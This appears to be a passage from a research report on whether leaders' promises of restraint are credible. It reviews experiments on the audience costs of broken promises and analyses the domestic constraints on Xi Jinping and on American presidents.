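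In *Punishing the Prince* (2008), Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith propose that leadership turnover could make promises more believable. They suppose that foreign governments punish the leader who cheated and not his country, by refusing to cooperate until someone else takes office. His citizens then have a material reason to replace him. If cooperation is worth 5 a year to them and he would otherwise stay for three more years, replacing him restores cooperation worth 15. They benefit overall if they lose 2 in removing him, as they might in an election, but not if they lose 40, as they might in a revolt. A democratic leader who foresees this has a stronger reason not to cheat.

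This idea answers Slantchev's objection to Fearon, because citizens who approved of the breach might still want a leader other countries will deal with. But it depends on whether foreign governments will forgive the successor. If a president secretly builds a banned weapon, the next president can condemn him and keep the weapon. Foreign governments would then have little reason to resume cooperation, and voters would gain little by changing presidents.

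Alliances provide the best record of what happens to promises after a change of leader, although scholars disagree about how well democracies keep them. Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara Mitchell found in 2000 that states had honoured their alliance commitments about three-quarters of the time when war tested them. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds found that autocracies and major powers were more likely to violate their commitments, as were states whose power or political institutions had changed since they signed. In *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004), Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch concluded that democracies were less reliable than other states, arguing that shifting majorities and changes of government make it harder for them to come to an ally's aid.

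In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel separated new leaders who relied on the same social groups as their predecessors from those who relied on different ones. A change in supporters made autocracies more likely to break an alliance but had much less effect on democracies. A foreign government should therefore not assume that every election endangers an alliance, or that an autocrat's promise will last because he faces no elections.

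Alliances are unusual promises, however. Governments sign them with friends, usually as formal treaties, and break them mainly by staying out of a war. A pledge of restraint may be an informal statement to a rival, and a government breaks it by doing something it wants to do.

The form of the promise seems to matter to citizens. In *Reneging on Alliances* (2023), Mark Souva, Weifang Xu and Quek, of the University of Hong Kong, tested several ways a leader might sidestep an alliance commitment. Tactics that reduce public disapproval when a leader abandons a threat did not work for a formal alliance. Citizens were more forgiving, though, if honouring the alliance would have been expensive.

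### Citizens who care about the policy

Experiments initially suggested that citizens take treaties seriously. Tomz (2008) asked Americans about an embargo on imports from Burma. According to Chaudoin's 2012 draft of *Promises or Policies?*, those told that the embargo would violate international law were 17 percent more likely to oppose it than those not told this.

In the published version of *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2014) asked whether this reaction survives when citizens already have a view of the policy. In a survey in May and June 2012, he told Americans about a politician's decision on whether to raise trade barriers. Everyone read one argument for the barriers and one against, and he randomly varied the one against. Some people read that the barriers would break international agreements. He also asked people for their general views on trade policy.

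Across the whole sample, approval fell significantly when people learned of the broken agreement. But almost all of the drop came from people with no opinion on trade, while those who supported or opposed free trade reacted much less. Chaudoin concluded that voters' preferences constrain a leader more than his promises do.

Suppose that breaking a promise lowers a leader's approval by 20 points among people with no opinion on the policy and does not change it among everyone else. His overall approval falls by 16 points if 80 percent of citizens have no opinion, but by only 6 if 30 percent have none. He should therefore lose the most approval when he breaks a promise on a subject few people have thought about. But people who have not thought about a subject are also unlikely to follow the news about it, so *q* may be lowest where *a* is highest. Chaudoin's experiment could not show this because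 he told everyone about the agreement.

Kenyans judged a real agreement by its results. Their government ratified the treaty of the International Criminal Court in 2005, and in 2011 the court began proceedings against six politicians over the violence that followed the 2007 election. In a national poll in January 2012, 82 percent of people in the western region of Nyanza were happy that the court was pursuing the six, compared with 44 percent in the Central region, although Kenya had made the same promise on behalf of both. In a draft paper, Chaudoin attributes the difference to local support for the politicians involved.

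In a follow-up experiment, Chaudoin gave people different reasons to oppose a policy that would violate a treaty. The prospect of foreign retaliation and an aversion to breaking the law influenced them more than inconsistency did. A foreign government may therefore be able to increase *a* by making clear how it would respond to a breach, but voters would then be reacting to the retaliation rather than the broken promise.

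A promise can also change what citizens want. In survey experiments on the Paris Agreement, Americans were much more willing to accept costly climate policies if their government had joined. This was true of Democrats, Republicans and independents, even though the agreement has no explicit penalties.

### Promising to stay out of a war

Levy and colleagues directly tested how people react when a president breaks a promise to stay out of a conflict. Between June and August 2014, they recruited 2,226 Americans through an online marketplace for small tasks and randomly assigned each to read one of six versions of a story. As in Tomz's 2007 experiment, a foreign country invaded its neighbour. The president either said the United States would stay out or threatened to send troops, and then either sent troops or did not. In two versions, a president who changed course cited new information about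 American interests and had the support of military experts.

| What the president said | What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Would stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops | 41% |
| Would stay out | Sent troops, citing new information | 51% |
| Would send troops | Sent troops | 53% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out | 29% |
| Would send troops | Stayed out, citing new information | 65% |

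Levy and colleagues isolated the effect of inconsistency by comparing presidents who did the same thing after saying different things. Among presidents who sent troops, the one who had promised to stay out was 12 points less popular than the one who had threatened to intervene. Among presidents who stayed out, the one who had made a threat was 22 points less popular. Citizens therefore punished empty threats more than broken promises to stay out, though they punished both.

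In this experiment, a president who had promised restraint had 51 percent approval if he kept his promise and 41 percent if he broke it. Having new information and expert support removed the whole penalty, leaving him at 51 percent either way. The same excuse helped a president who abandoned a threat even more, making him 14 points more popular than one who had stayed out from the beginning.

Participants may have been more lenient about the broken promise because they assumed the president had a reason for it. Among those who read nothing about new information, those whose president had broken a promise were 8 points more likely to think he had received some. Participants may also have understood "stay out" to mean "stay out for now". Levy and colleagues suggest that a promise with explicit conditions might produce a larger penalty, because citizens could more easily tell when the president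 had broken it.

Abandoning a threat increased the share of participants who thought the president incompetent by more than 30 points, compared with 8 points for breaking a promise to stay out. But each increased the share who thought other countries would doubt America's word by more than 30 points. Citizens can evidently recognize that a broken promise harms their country's credibility without being very angry with the leader who broke it.

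Quek gave the name "Type II audience cost" to the political loss a leader suffers for entering a conflict after promising not to fight. In *Type II Audience Costs* (2017), he used an experiment to divide this loss into an inconsistency cost and the loss of a "nonbelligerence dividend", the extra approval a leader gets for keeping the peace. He argues that this reverses some objections to research on threats. Citizens' dislike of belligerence does not help make a threat believable, but it gives a leader who has promised peace a reason to keep his promise, because he loses approval for belligerence only if he breaks it.

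The dividend depends on citizens preferring peace in the particular case, and the American results suggest they may not. Participants in Levy and colleagues' experiment approved about equally of a president who stayed out as promised and one who fought as threatened, so a president had no dividend to lose. There would also be little dividend for a leader who broke his promise by secretly developing a weapon, since he would not be taking his country into a war.

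Even the inconsistency cost is uncertain, and it has proved less robust for broken promises than for broken threats. Takei and Paolino's *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) repeated Levy and colleagues' experiment in July and August 2021. Americans again punished a president who abandoned a threat, but they supported one who went to war after promising to stay out no less than one who had been consistent. Takei and Paolino suggest that the penalty may depend on the period or the context.

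Most of these experiments used American participants. Han and Fu, in *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In*, designed a comparable test for China, with eight versions of a territorial dispute. In some, the government escalates after pledging restraint and blames foreign interference or a betrayal of trust. They expect the Chinese public to disapprove of the inconsistency, and they ask whether these justifications reduce the disapproval. Their 2025 conference abstract gives hypotheses but no results.

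### Damage abroad

Foreigners can also punish a leader for breaking a promise, by refusing to believe the next one. Takei tested this in an experiment published in 2025. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read about an imaginary military buildup in the 2030s by either China or Japan. Takei told half of them that the buildup departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. All then rated how likely they would be to believe that country's future commitments.

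For China, learning of the broken commitment lowered the average rating by 0.40 on a four-point scale, and the share of people likely to believe China fell by 18 points. For Japan, the rating fell by 0.16 and the share by 5 points, a drop that could have been due to chance. Americans judged a rival more harshly than an ally for the same conduct. But learning of the breach did not measurably reduce their willingness to work with either government, and other measures of reputation showed no greater damage to China than to Japan.

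Patell and Guest cite this experiment as evidence that audience costs can make assurances credible, but it supports a narrower claim. Takei measured a country's reputation among foreigners, not the domestic political consequences for its leader, and left open whether fear of losing that reputation makes a promise more believable. An earlier experiment by Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro (2021) comes closer to testing this. Americans who read that China had broken past commitments were less likely to believe a new assurance from it, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. However, these participants also read that China had behaved more aggressively, so they may have been reacting to the aggression.

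A bad reputation abroad may be harder to repair than one at home. In *Managing the Costs of Backing Down* (2024), Quek, Shoko Kohama and Atsushi Tago ran experiments in Japan based on the country's real dispute with China. The strategies that reduced a leader's domestic costs of backing down generally did not reduce the damage to his country's reputation abroad. If broken promises work the same way, a leader could persuade his voters to accept an excuse without convincing foreign governments.

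### Why hawks can afford to make peace

A leader's reputation affects whether he can promise restraint. Richard Nixon, a lifelong anticommunist, went to China in 1972, and many people have since argued that a more dovish president could not have done so. Kenneth Schultz examined this idea in *The Politics of Risking Peace* (2005). A leader who offers peace to a distrusted rival takes a political risk, because the rival may exploit the offer. Voters can forgive a hawk more easily, since they do not suspect him of naivety about the rival.

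A hawk's support for an agreement can also give voters evidence that it is sound. Suppose that half of all possible agreements with a rival are sound. A dove would sign all the sound ones and 80 percent of the unsound ones. A hawk would sign 80 percent of the sound ones and 20 percent of the unsound ones. Out of 100 agreements, the dove would sign 90, of which 50 are sound, and the hawk would sign 50, of which 40 are sound. A voter who knows nothing else should think an agreement has a 56 percent chance of being sound if the dove signed it and an 80 percent chance if the hawk did.

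In survey experiments reported in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), Mattes and Weeks found evidence that hawks are in a better position at home to seek reconciliation with an enemy. People had more confidence in the policy when a hawk pursued it, and they tended to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. The advantage remained whether the effort succeeded or failed. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck found a related pattern, in which party leaders have an incentive to act as people expect of their party when they are in Congress but to do the opposite when they are in the White House.

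These findings explain why a hawk is politically able to promise restraint, but they don't explain why he would keep the promise. Kertzer and Brutger found that hawkish citizens mind threats less than doves do, so a hawkish president who abandoned a peace agreement might please the voters he relies on most, which would make *a* small or negative. A dove would probably anger his own supporters by doing the same. The foreign government may have to choose between a leader who can get an agreement accepted at home and one who would lose more support by breaking it.

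A hawk's agreement is more likely than a dove's to last after the leader leaves office, because the dovish party probably wanted it anyway and the hawkish party would have to repudiate its own leader to attack it.

### How far the findings on threats carry over

The experiments suggest that citizens who dislike an empty threat may also dislike a broken promise, but less strongly and less consistently. They also make punishment look easier than it is, because in every experiment the researchers told participants about the breach, which sets *q* at 1. That is realistic for a promise to stay out of a war, since a government cannot hide an invasion for long, but *q* could be far lower for a promise not to develop a weapon. If citizens would impose a penalty of 12 but have only a one in four chance of finding out, the leader's expected penalty is 3.

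The statistical studies of threats apply even less well to pledges of restraint. They use reciprocation and compliance to measure how a target responds to a demand, but a pledge of restraint contains no demand. A state that believes such a pledge may respond by building fewer weapons or postponing an attack, and neither would appear in a record of militarized disputes.

In theory, audience costs help most when a rival does not know what a leader wants, because a threat the leader would be punished for abandoning can reveal it. They may help less when the rival mainly worries that the leader will have a stronger reason to break his word later. *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems* tests this distinction and finds that audience costs reduce the likelihood of conflict only when such commitment problems are not the main concern.

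A pledge of restraint often raises that concern. If a state is growing stronger, *g* rises while the penalty at home may stay the same. In the extreme case of a decisive strategic advantage, Patell and Guest expect the gains from breaking a promise to outweigh ordinary audience costs. In less extreme cases, a domestic audience is most likely to hold a leader to the pledge if a breach would be easy to see, the gain from it would be modest, and enough of the people who keep the leader in power wanted restraint for their own reasons.

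## 2013 to 2026: what can bind a Chinese leader

A Chinese leader does not face voters, so any punishment at home for breaking his word to another state has to come from the public by other means, or from the officials and generals around him. The public and the party elite meet Weeks's three conditions for an audience cost to different degrees, and the elite's position has changed a great deal since Xi Jinping succeeded Hu Jintao in 2012.

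### Protests the government allows

In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States called the bombing a mistake, but few people in China believed it. For several days the Chinese authorities let crowds throw stones at the American embassy in Beijing and provided buses to take students there. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan, and the Chinese pilot died. People were angry again, but this time the authorities prevented street protests.

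Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that Washington could learn something from China's decisions both to allow and to stifle nationalist protests, because protests are risky for an authoritarian government and damaging to repress. In May 1919, for example, students protesting against the Versailles peace settlement also turned on the Chinese officials they blamed for it, and the government dismissed three of those officials.

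Suppose a government would gain 8 units by giving way in a dispute instead of holding out. If the streets are empty, it gives way. But if tens of thousands of people are outside a foreign embassy, a concession might turn them against the government. If the chance of that is 5 percent and the government would lose 300 units, the expected loss is 15, which is more than the gain of 8, so the government holds out. A foreign negotiator who can see the crowd can make the same calculation. The signal is credible even when the government buses the protesters in, because a crowd it helped to assemble can still get out of hand.

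Preventing protests has the opposite effect. It left Chinese leaders free to settle in 2001, and they released the American crew after 11 days. Weiss's later book, *Powerful Patriots*, which covers 1978 to 2012, describes repressing anti-foreign protests as a credible signal of reassurance, because the government gives up some political support at home for the sake of cooperation abroad.

In Weiss's theory, a government comes closest to pledging restraint when it disappoints its own nationalists. Doing so harms the government immediately, as a sunk cost does, and shows that it wants calm now. But it creates no audience cost, because it gives no one at home a reason to punish the government for changing its mind a year later.

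### How foreigners read Chinese anger

Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* notes that many foreign governments routinely monitor what Chinese internet users write about their countries. Beijing often tells these governments that popular nationalism limits its room to compromise, although it has extensive means of controlling public opinion.

Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 international affairs experts, most of them in Asian countries, about an imaginary crisis between China and their own country. They judged the crisis before and after a public threat from Beijing, a wave of online outrage and street demonstrations. Afterwards, they thought China was more likely to use force, impose economic punishment and refuse to back down. But their policy preferences generally moved against Beijing's interests, and Chubb identifies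 provocation as the main effect. A foreign government can believe that Chinese leaders are under pressure and still prepare to resist them.

The experts saw a threat, an online campaign and demonstrations together, so their answers do not show how much the public anger added to the threat, or whether Chinese leaders were constrained. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, offers an explanation that does not require leaders to be vulnerable. Vivid public anger draws foreigners' attention to a threat, while the state's visible management of that anger assures them that the state will not carry out the threat if they comply. In Chubb's reconstruction of the 2012 crisis over Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea, online nationalism helped China deter the Philippines from resisting its seizure of the reef.

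If Chubb is right, the government's control over public anger makes its threats more useful, because the other side can expect calm in return for a concession. But that control also makes the public a poor check on the government's promises, because officials who can calm public anger after the Philippines yields can probably do the same after breaking their own word.

### What Chinese citizens punish

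Survey experiments show that many Chinese citizens object when their government backs down. *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Costs in an Authoritarian Regime* (Li and Chen 2021) reports three waves of experiments with 5,375 adults. In 2014, according to their 2018 preprint, Li and Chen presented Tomz's scenario of an invaded country to 3,261 people from a Chinese online panel, who were younger, better educated and more urban than the population. Disapproval was 12 points higher when the government had threatened to intervene and then backed down than when it had stayed out from the beginning. Tomz found a 16-point difference in the United States.

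However, the increase was 14 points in the second wave but only 5.6 in the first, small enough to be due to chance. The Chinese penalty also did not grow steadily as the government escalated. It fell to about 7 points when the government had moved or used its forces before backing down, and rose to 13 only if Chinese soldiers had died. The American penalty reached 32 points after casualties. Li and Chen suggest that Chinese citizens gave their government credit for a show of strength, even one that achieved nothing.

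Chinese respondents may have found it odd to imagine their government driving an invader out of a third country, since official policy stresses non-intervention. In May 2015 Li and Chen therefore asked 2,114 people about a hypothetical United Nations peacekeeping mission. Depending on the version, China stayed out, sent peacekeepers, promised to send them but did not, or sent them and withdrew them halfway through. The mission failed in every version. Disapproval was 7.3 points higher after the empty promise than when China stayed out, and 10 points higher after the withdrawal.

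This is better evidence about promises than the invasion story. Sending the peacekeepers made no difference to disapproval, so people objected to the government saying one thing and doing another, not to the policy itself. Of those who disapproved of backing out and gave a usable reason, 62 percent mentioned China's reputation and credibility. When Li and Chen asked all respondents whether countries must honour their commitments, 78 percent said they must and 17 percent said it depended on the situation.

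Breaking a promise of restraint may bring a country something its citizens want, whereas no citizen would gain if China broke a promise to act such as its pledge to send peacekeepers. In September 2015, alongside President Obama, Xi said that China did not intend to militarize the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, where it was building artificial islands. By 2018 American officials were reporting Chinese missiles there. Beijing replied that it was entitled to defend its own territory. Xi suffered no visible penalty at home, where citizens who thought the islands were Chinese had little reason to object to the missiles.

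### Explanations that work

Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, tested how official language affects approval in China's territorial and maritime disputes. One of their two experiments used a hypothetical crisis, and the other reminded people of selected recent events. Citizens disapproved more strongly when the government did nothing after an explicit threat to use force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. They also viewed the government more favourably if it presented restraint as a step towards later success, or appealed to China's history of injustice at foreign hands.

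A Chinese leader can therefore satisfy public opinion with tough talk and still avoid a fight, as long as he does not say exactly what he will do. China's past conduct seems to fit this. Looking back over three decades, Tønnesson (2023) argues in *When and How China De-escalates in Crises* that China tends to back down amid heavy rhetoric when it risks a major conflict, and to advance when it expects little resistance.

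A leader can make even a clear retreat more popular by explaining it well. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) asked Chinese participants to consider an imaginary conflict with Japan in which their leader makes concessions. Four approaches made him more popular than simply conceding: threatening economic sanctions instead of force, describing China as a peaceful nation, pointing to the cost of war for its development, and accepting mediation by the United Nations. Backing down in the face of American military threats made him less popular than conceding without explanation, especially among nationalists and hawks.

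American pressure could therefore make it harder for a Chinese leader to accept restraint. If he promised restraint and later wanted to abandon it, the first three explanations would help him less, since they all justify holding back. He would need a different excuse, such as a betrayal of trust by the other side, which Han and Fu included in their design.

Nearly all this work concerns territory, sovereignty or the use of force, where public feeling is strongest. Trade is the main exception. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war* (2026) reported a survey of 2,506 mainland adults, conducted between late October 2025 and early January 2026, in which the public appeared "ready to deal but not back down" and wanted Washington to treat Beijing as an equal. *Harnessing the Masses*, a dissertation on Chinese opinion in international conflicts, concludes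 that citizens weigh a conflict's costs, and that support for a hawkish policy can dwindle until leaders have a reason to retreat. Neither nationalism nor this weighing of costs helps much in predicting how people would react to a breach on a technical subject that few of them have an opinion about.

### Who hears of a retreat

Outside an experiment, a Chinese leader has considerable control over who learns what he promised and what he then did. In June 2020 Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan Valley, on the disputed border. India announced within a day that 20 of its men had died. China said nothing about its own losses until February 2021, when it acknowledged four deaths. Police detained people who questioned the number online. By waiting, the government avoided any public pressure that an immediate announcement would have produced during the most dangerous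 months of the dispute.

Citizens who do hear of a retreat also have trouble meeting the first of Weeks's conditions, acting together against the leader. When Li and Chen asked what people would do if they disliked a foreign policy, 40 percent said they would do nothing, 17 percent would complain on social media, 11 percent would complain to the government, and 2 percent mentioned protest. Li and Chen suspect that leaders take online complaints seriously because they could grow into demonstrations. But they also cite research by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who found that Chinese censors tolerate much criticism of the government and concentrate on deleting posts that could lead to collective action.

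Fear of the authorities also affects what people tell researchers. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys* compared direct questions about the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) with list experiments, in which people say only how many statements on a list they agree with. Some people get a list with one extra, sensitive statement. If they agree with 2.6 statements on average and the others agree with 2.0, about 60 percent must agree with the sensitive one, though nobody has said so individually. Support for the party exceeded 90 percent in direct questions and was between 50 and 70 percent in list experiments.

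The experiments on audience costs compare disapproval between stories, so this concealment doesn't change their results if people hide the same amount whichever story they read. But if people become more cautious when the government in the story has plainly failed, the experiments underestimate the penalty. Chinese citizens may be angrier about broken commitments than they admit, and still have no safe way to act on that anger.

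Public pressure occasionally has some effect. In November 2022 people in several Chinese cities protested against the government's strict Covid controls, and on 7 December the government dropped most of them. The virus was already spreading too fast to contain and the economy was suffering, so the protests may only have hastened the decision. The protesters also knew about the controls first-hand, having lived under them for almost three years, but they would learn of a secret breach of an international promise only if someone told them.

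### Hu and his colleagues

The party elite is far better informed. Li and Chen quote the political scientist Susan Shirk's estimate that fewer than 500 people have a say in choosing China's leader: the Central Committee, the party's retired elders and the top commanders. Weeks's two main questions about such a group were whether the leader controls the security services and whether he controls appointments. Succession also matters, because insiders who want to remove a leader have to agree on his replacement.

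Party insiders were well placed to constrain Hu Jintao, who led the party from 2002 to 2012. His predecessor, Jiang Zemin, stayed on as chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, until September 2004. Even after that, the commission's senior generals, Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou, had joined it under Jiang. The official in charge of the police and courts sat on the Politburo Standing Committee, then a group of nine who divided the main areas of policy among themselves. Hu ranked first but could not easily dismiss the others.

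Hu did not choose his successor either. In June 2007 more than 400 senior officials voted informally on candidates for the Politburo. That autumn Xi joined the Standing Committee, ranked just above Li Keqiang, whom many observers thought Hu preferred. Hu retired on schedule in 2012 and gave up the military chairmanship at the same time.

Party insiders had also removed leaders before. Deng Xiaoping and other elders forced out two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989, mainly over their handling of student protests and political reform. Hu Yaobang's critics also objected to his warmth towards Japan, including his invitation to 3,000 young Japanese to visit China. Leaders faced an elite audience, and to the extent that foreign policy mattered to it, it punished a leader for being too friendly to a rival.

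Later insiders showed little sign of having softer views. Weiss examined five surveys of Chinese citizens, internet users and elites, and found that attitudes were more hawkish than dovish overall, and most hawkish among elites and internet users. In Hu's time the elite could probably have punished a leader who backed down from a threat, but was less likely to punish one who broke a promise to hold back.

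### Xi's control of the police, the army and promotions

Xi became general secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission on the same day in November 2012. The Standing Committee shrank from nine members to seven and no longer included the official in charge of the police. Zhou Yongkang, who had held that post under Hu, received a life sentence for corruption in 2015. Guo Boxiong received one in 2016, and Xu Caihou died while under investigation. Xi became chairman of a new National Security Commission, and since January 2018 the People's Armed Police, the force that deals with riots, has answered only to the military commission he heads.

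Xi also gained control over promotions. Before the 2017 party congress, the leadership abandoned the informal ballot, which the state news agency Xinhua said had encouraged vote-buying. Xi instead held private conversations with 57 senior figures about who should join the next Politburo. Officials can learn from a ballot how many of their colleagues agree with them, even if the leader ignores the result, but in a private conversation with him they learn only what he wants them to know.

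Other rules make it harder for insiders to talk to each other. Since 2015 the party's disciplinary code has forbidden members from making "improper" comments on the leadership's major policies, and since 2017 members of the Politburo have had to send Xi a written report on their work every year. These rules are designed to take away the freedom to talk, which Weeks counted among the advantages some insiders have over ordinary citizens.

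In March 2018 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, voted by 2,958 to 2 to remove the presidency's two-term limit. The legal effect was modest, because the limit had never applied to the posts that hold the real power, general secretary and military chairman. But the limit had been the clearest sign that a leader would step down after ten years. In October 2022 Xi took a third term as general secretary. Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, the most prominent members of the Standing Committee who were not close to him, both retired at 67, a year before the customary retirement age. None of their replacements was an obvious successor to Xi.

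A known successor gives unhappy insiders someone to rally around and some idea of who would keep their jobs. Without one, removing Xi could start a struggle that any of the plotters might lose. An official who disliked one of Xi's decisions might still accept it to avoid that risk.

### The purge of the generals

The military purges are the strongest evidence of Xi's power over individual members of the elite. In October 2022 the party appointed six officers to serve under him on the Central Military Commission. Xi dismissed one of them, Li Shangfu, as defence minister a year later. In October 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman, and Miao Hua, who had overseen political work in the armed forces. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. That left only Zhang Shengmin,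 who runs the military's anticorruption work, in good standing.

Zhang Youxia's fall was the most surprising. His father had fought alongside Xi's father in the civil war, and Xi had kept him on well past the usual retirement age. The official announcement cited serious violations of discipline and law. The military's newspaper went further and accused him and Liu of trampling on the system that gives the chairman final authority. Outsiders cannot tell whether the two men had actually resisted Xi or whether the accusation was the standard way to justify removing them.

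The stag hunt that Weeks used to describe plots shows why purges can both protect a leader and endanger him. In the earlier example, a plotter who stood to gain 10 or lose 90 had to be at least 90 percent sure that his colleague would join him, because keeping quiet was safe. Suppose instead that an official who keeps quiet has a one in three chance of being purged anyway and losing 90. He then loses 30 on average by keeping quiet, so he should act if he is more than 60 percent sure of his colleague. Xi can counter this by watching his generals more closely, so that they never become even 60 percent sure of one another.

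An officer in this position who plotted against Xi would be trying to save himself, and would care little whether Xi had kept his word to Washington. The plot would therefore not be a punishment for a broken promise.

### Is China still a party-based regime?

Shirk argued in *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018) that Xi was returning China to personalistic rule by undoing the fixed terms, retirement ages and division of labour that Deng and his colleagues had introduced to prevent another Mao. If she is right, China has moved away from the autocracies whose threats Weeks found met little resistance and towards those whose threats met the most.

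In *Chinese Politics in the Xi Jinping Era* (2016), Cheng Li accepted that Xi had become very powerful but thought collective leadership would survive, because two rival coalitions still shared the top posts and each needed the other. That view was reasonable in 2016 but is much harder to defend after the 2022 party congress, which left the coalition associated with Hu Jintao and Li Keqiang without a seat on the Standing Committee.

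Joseph Fewsmith questions the starting point of both arguments. In *Rethinking Chinese Politics* (2021), he argues that the party's rules never bound its leaders very firmly, and that Hu was weak because Jiang's allies surrounded him. If rules did constrain Hu, Xi has destroyed something that would take years to rebuild. But if the constraint was a balance of power, it could return as soon as Xi weakens or a new leader takes over with rivals around him.

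Published measures of personalism do not settle the dispute. The best-known index, from *How Dictatorships Work* (2018) by Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, is based on eight questions about each dictatorship in each year, including whether the leader personally controls the security apparatus and appointments to the party's leadership. The data run from 1946 to 2010, so they end under Hu, before Xi took power. Xi now appears to have personal control of both security and appointments. But he has not founded a new party, which would be another sign of personalism in the index. The Politburo also still meets regularly, though outsiders disagree about whether it does more than approve his decisions.

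Kyle Jaros and Jennifer Pan measured the change by counting who appeared in nearly two million provincial newspaper articles from 2011 to 2014. *China's Newsmakers* (2018) reports signs that power became more personal and more centralized after Xi took over, though the pattern varied among provinces. Newspaper coverage is some guide to power because it reflects whom editors think it wise to praise, but it cannot show whether those people could be overruled.

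The statistical evidence on autocratic audience costs predates this period. Weeks's data on disputes end in 1999, and Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's estimates end in 2007. Any credibility those studies found for China reflects a leadership that worked differently. Chyzh's finding that "bossism" lacks effective constraints may be the most relevant now.

Surveys of ordinary party members are weak evidence about the elite, but they do not suggest a demanding audience. In Li and Chen's replication of Tomz, backing down raised disapproval by 6.3 points among party members and 11 points among everyone else, though the gap between the groups could easily be due to chance. In the later survey, party members with degrees were the group most willing to express dissatisfaction with foreign policy and most likely to say they would complain to the government, which would inform a leader but not threaten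 him.

On balance, Shirk's reading fits events since 2022 better than Li's. Xi still depends on millions of officials to carry out his orders, and they can delay or distort them. The Central Committee could in principle choose another general secretary. But no group has shown that it can overrule him on a major question, let alone remove him, so foreign governments could not count on any group to constrain him.

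### One man's promise

Concentrated power can help a government that wants to make a promise. Xi does not need a legislature to approve an agreement, and he will not lose an election to someone who campaigned against it. He can censor nationalists who complain about a concession, or explain it to them in terms they like. He is also better placed than Hu was to make generals and ministries accept a decision that China should refrain from something. He can keep a promise for as long as he wants to and remains in power.

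Xi's subordinates may not always tell him whether they are keeping a promise he has made. Officials who fear a leader have reason to hide bad news, and Shirk warns that under personal rule nobody dares to correct the leader's mistakes. In 2023 Xi replaced the top commanders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's nuclear missiles, amid reports of corruption. If he had not known what was happening there, he might also miss a laboratory or a military unit that was ignoring his promise.

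The greater difficulty comes if Xi changes his mind. The public might never hear of a breach, and might approve if it did. Senior officials would know, but they would risk their careers or their freedom by objecting. Few people in China can make Xi keep a promise he no longer wants to keep, and this applies as much to his government's statements on AI as to its promises about islands or missiles.

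A foreign government therefore has to rely on Xi's own view of China's interests, which it can influence. If it can detect a breach and respond in a way that hurts China, Xi has a reason to comply even if nobody at home would punish him. He turned 73 in June 2026 and has no designated heir, so a promise meant to last 20 years will almost certainly pass to a successor. That successor could have the same reason to comply, whether or not colleagues in the leadership can control them.

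## 2016 to 2026: what can bind an American president

An American president who breaks a promise can lose votes, face a congressional investigation and see his private deliberations reported in the press, so in principle he has far more to fear at home than Xi does. Myrick (2026), in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, lists three advantages that scholars have attributed to democracies because their leaders answer to voters and to other branches of government: stable foreign policies, believable signals to adversaries and reliable commitments to allies. She argues that partisan polarization has eroded all three in the United States. By polarization she means both the widening policy gap between the parties and the growing dislike between their supporters. Drezner (2022), in *The Death of the Democratic Advantage?*, blames the rise of populism for a similar loss of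 credibility among democracies.

### Voters who forgive their own side

An audience cost depends on how much support a president loses by breaking his word, not on how many people dislike him. Suppose 40 percent of voters belong to the president's party, 40 percent to the opposition and 20 percent to neither. In a mildly divided country, a president who keeps a promise might have the approval of 80 percent of his own party, 40 percent of the opposition and 60 percent of independents, or 60 percent overall. If he breaks it and loses 20 points in every group, his overall approval falls to 40 percent.

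In a polarized country, a president might have the approval of 90 percent of his own party and 5 percent of the opposition whatever he does. If he breaks his promise, his approval falls only among independents, from 50 to 30 percent, and his overall rating drops from 48 to 44. He is less popular than the first president while he keeps his promise, but he loses only 4 points when he breaks it. He may not worry much about those 4 points, because politicians in very polarized countries concentrate on mobilizing their own base, as Myrick explains in Review of Democracy's *When Democracies Start to Self-Destruct* (2025).

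Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to imagine a crisis with an adversary. Half read about a President Kamala Harris and half about a President Donald Trump. People tended to approve of a policy when their own party's president adopted it and disapprove when the other party's president did, especially if they were strong partisans. Myrick concludes that strong partisans are worse at holding presidents to account over foreign policy.

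However, her experiment compares two presidents who do the same thing, not one president who either keeps or breaks his word. Suppose 85 percent of Republicans and 25 percent of Democrats approve of Trump if he keeps his word, and 70 percent and 10 percent approve if he breaks it. The parties are 60 points apart in both cases, but his approval falls by 15 points in each party when he breaks his word.

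Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, measured how much Americans punish a leader who makes a threat and then backs down. Their survey, conducted during the 2016 presidential transition, varied whether the leader was Trump, Barack Obama or simply "The President". Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally. But both Trump and Obama could reduce the penalty by saying that backing down was in America's interest, and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this justification from him.

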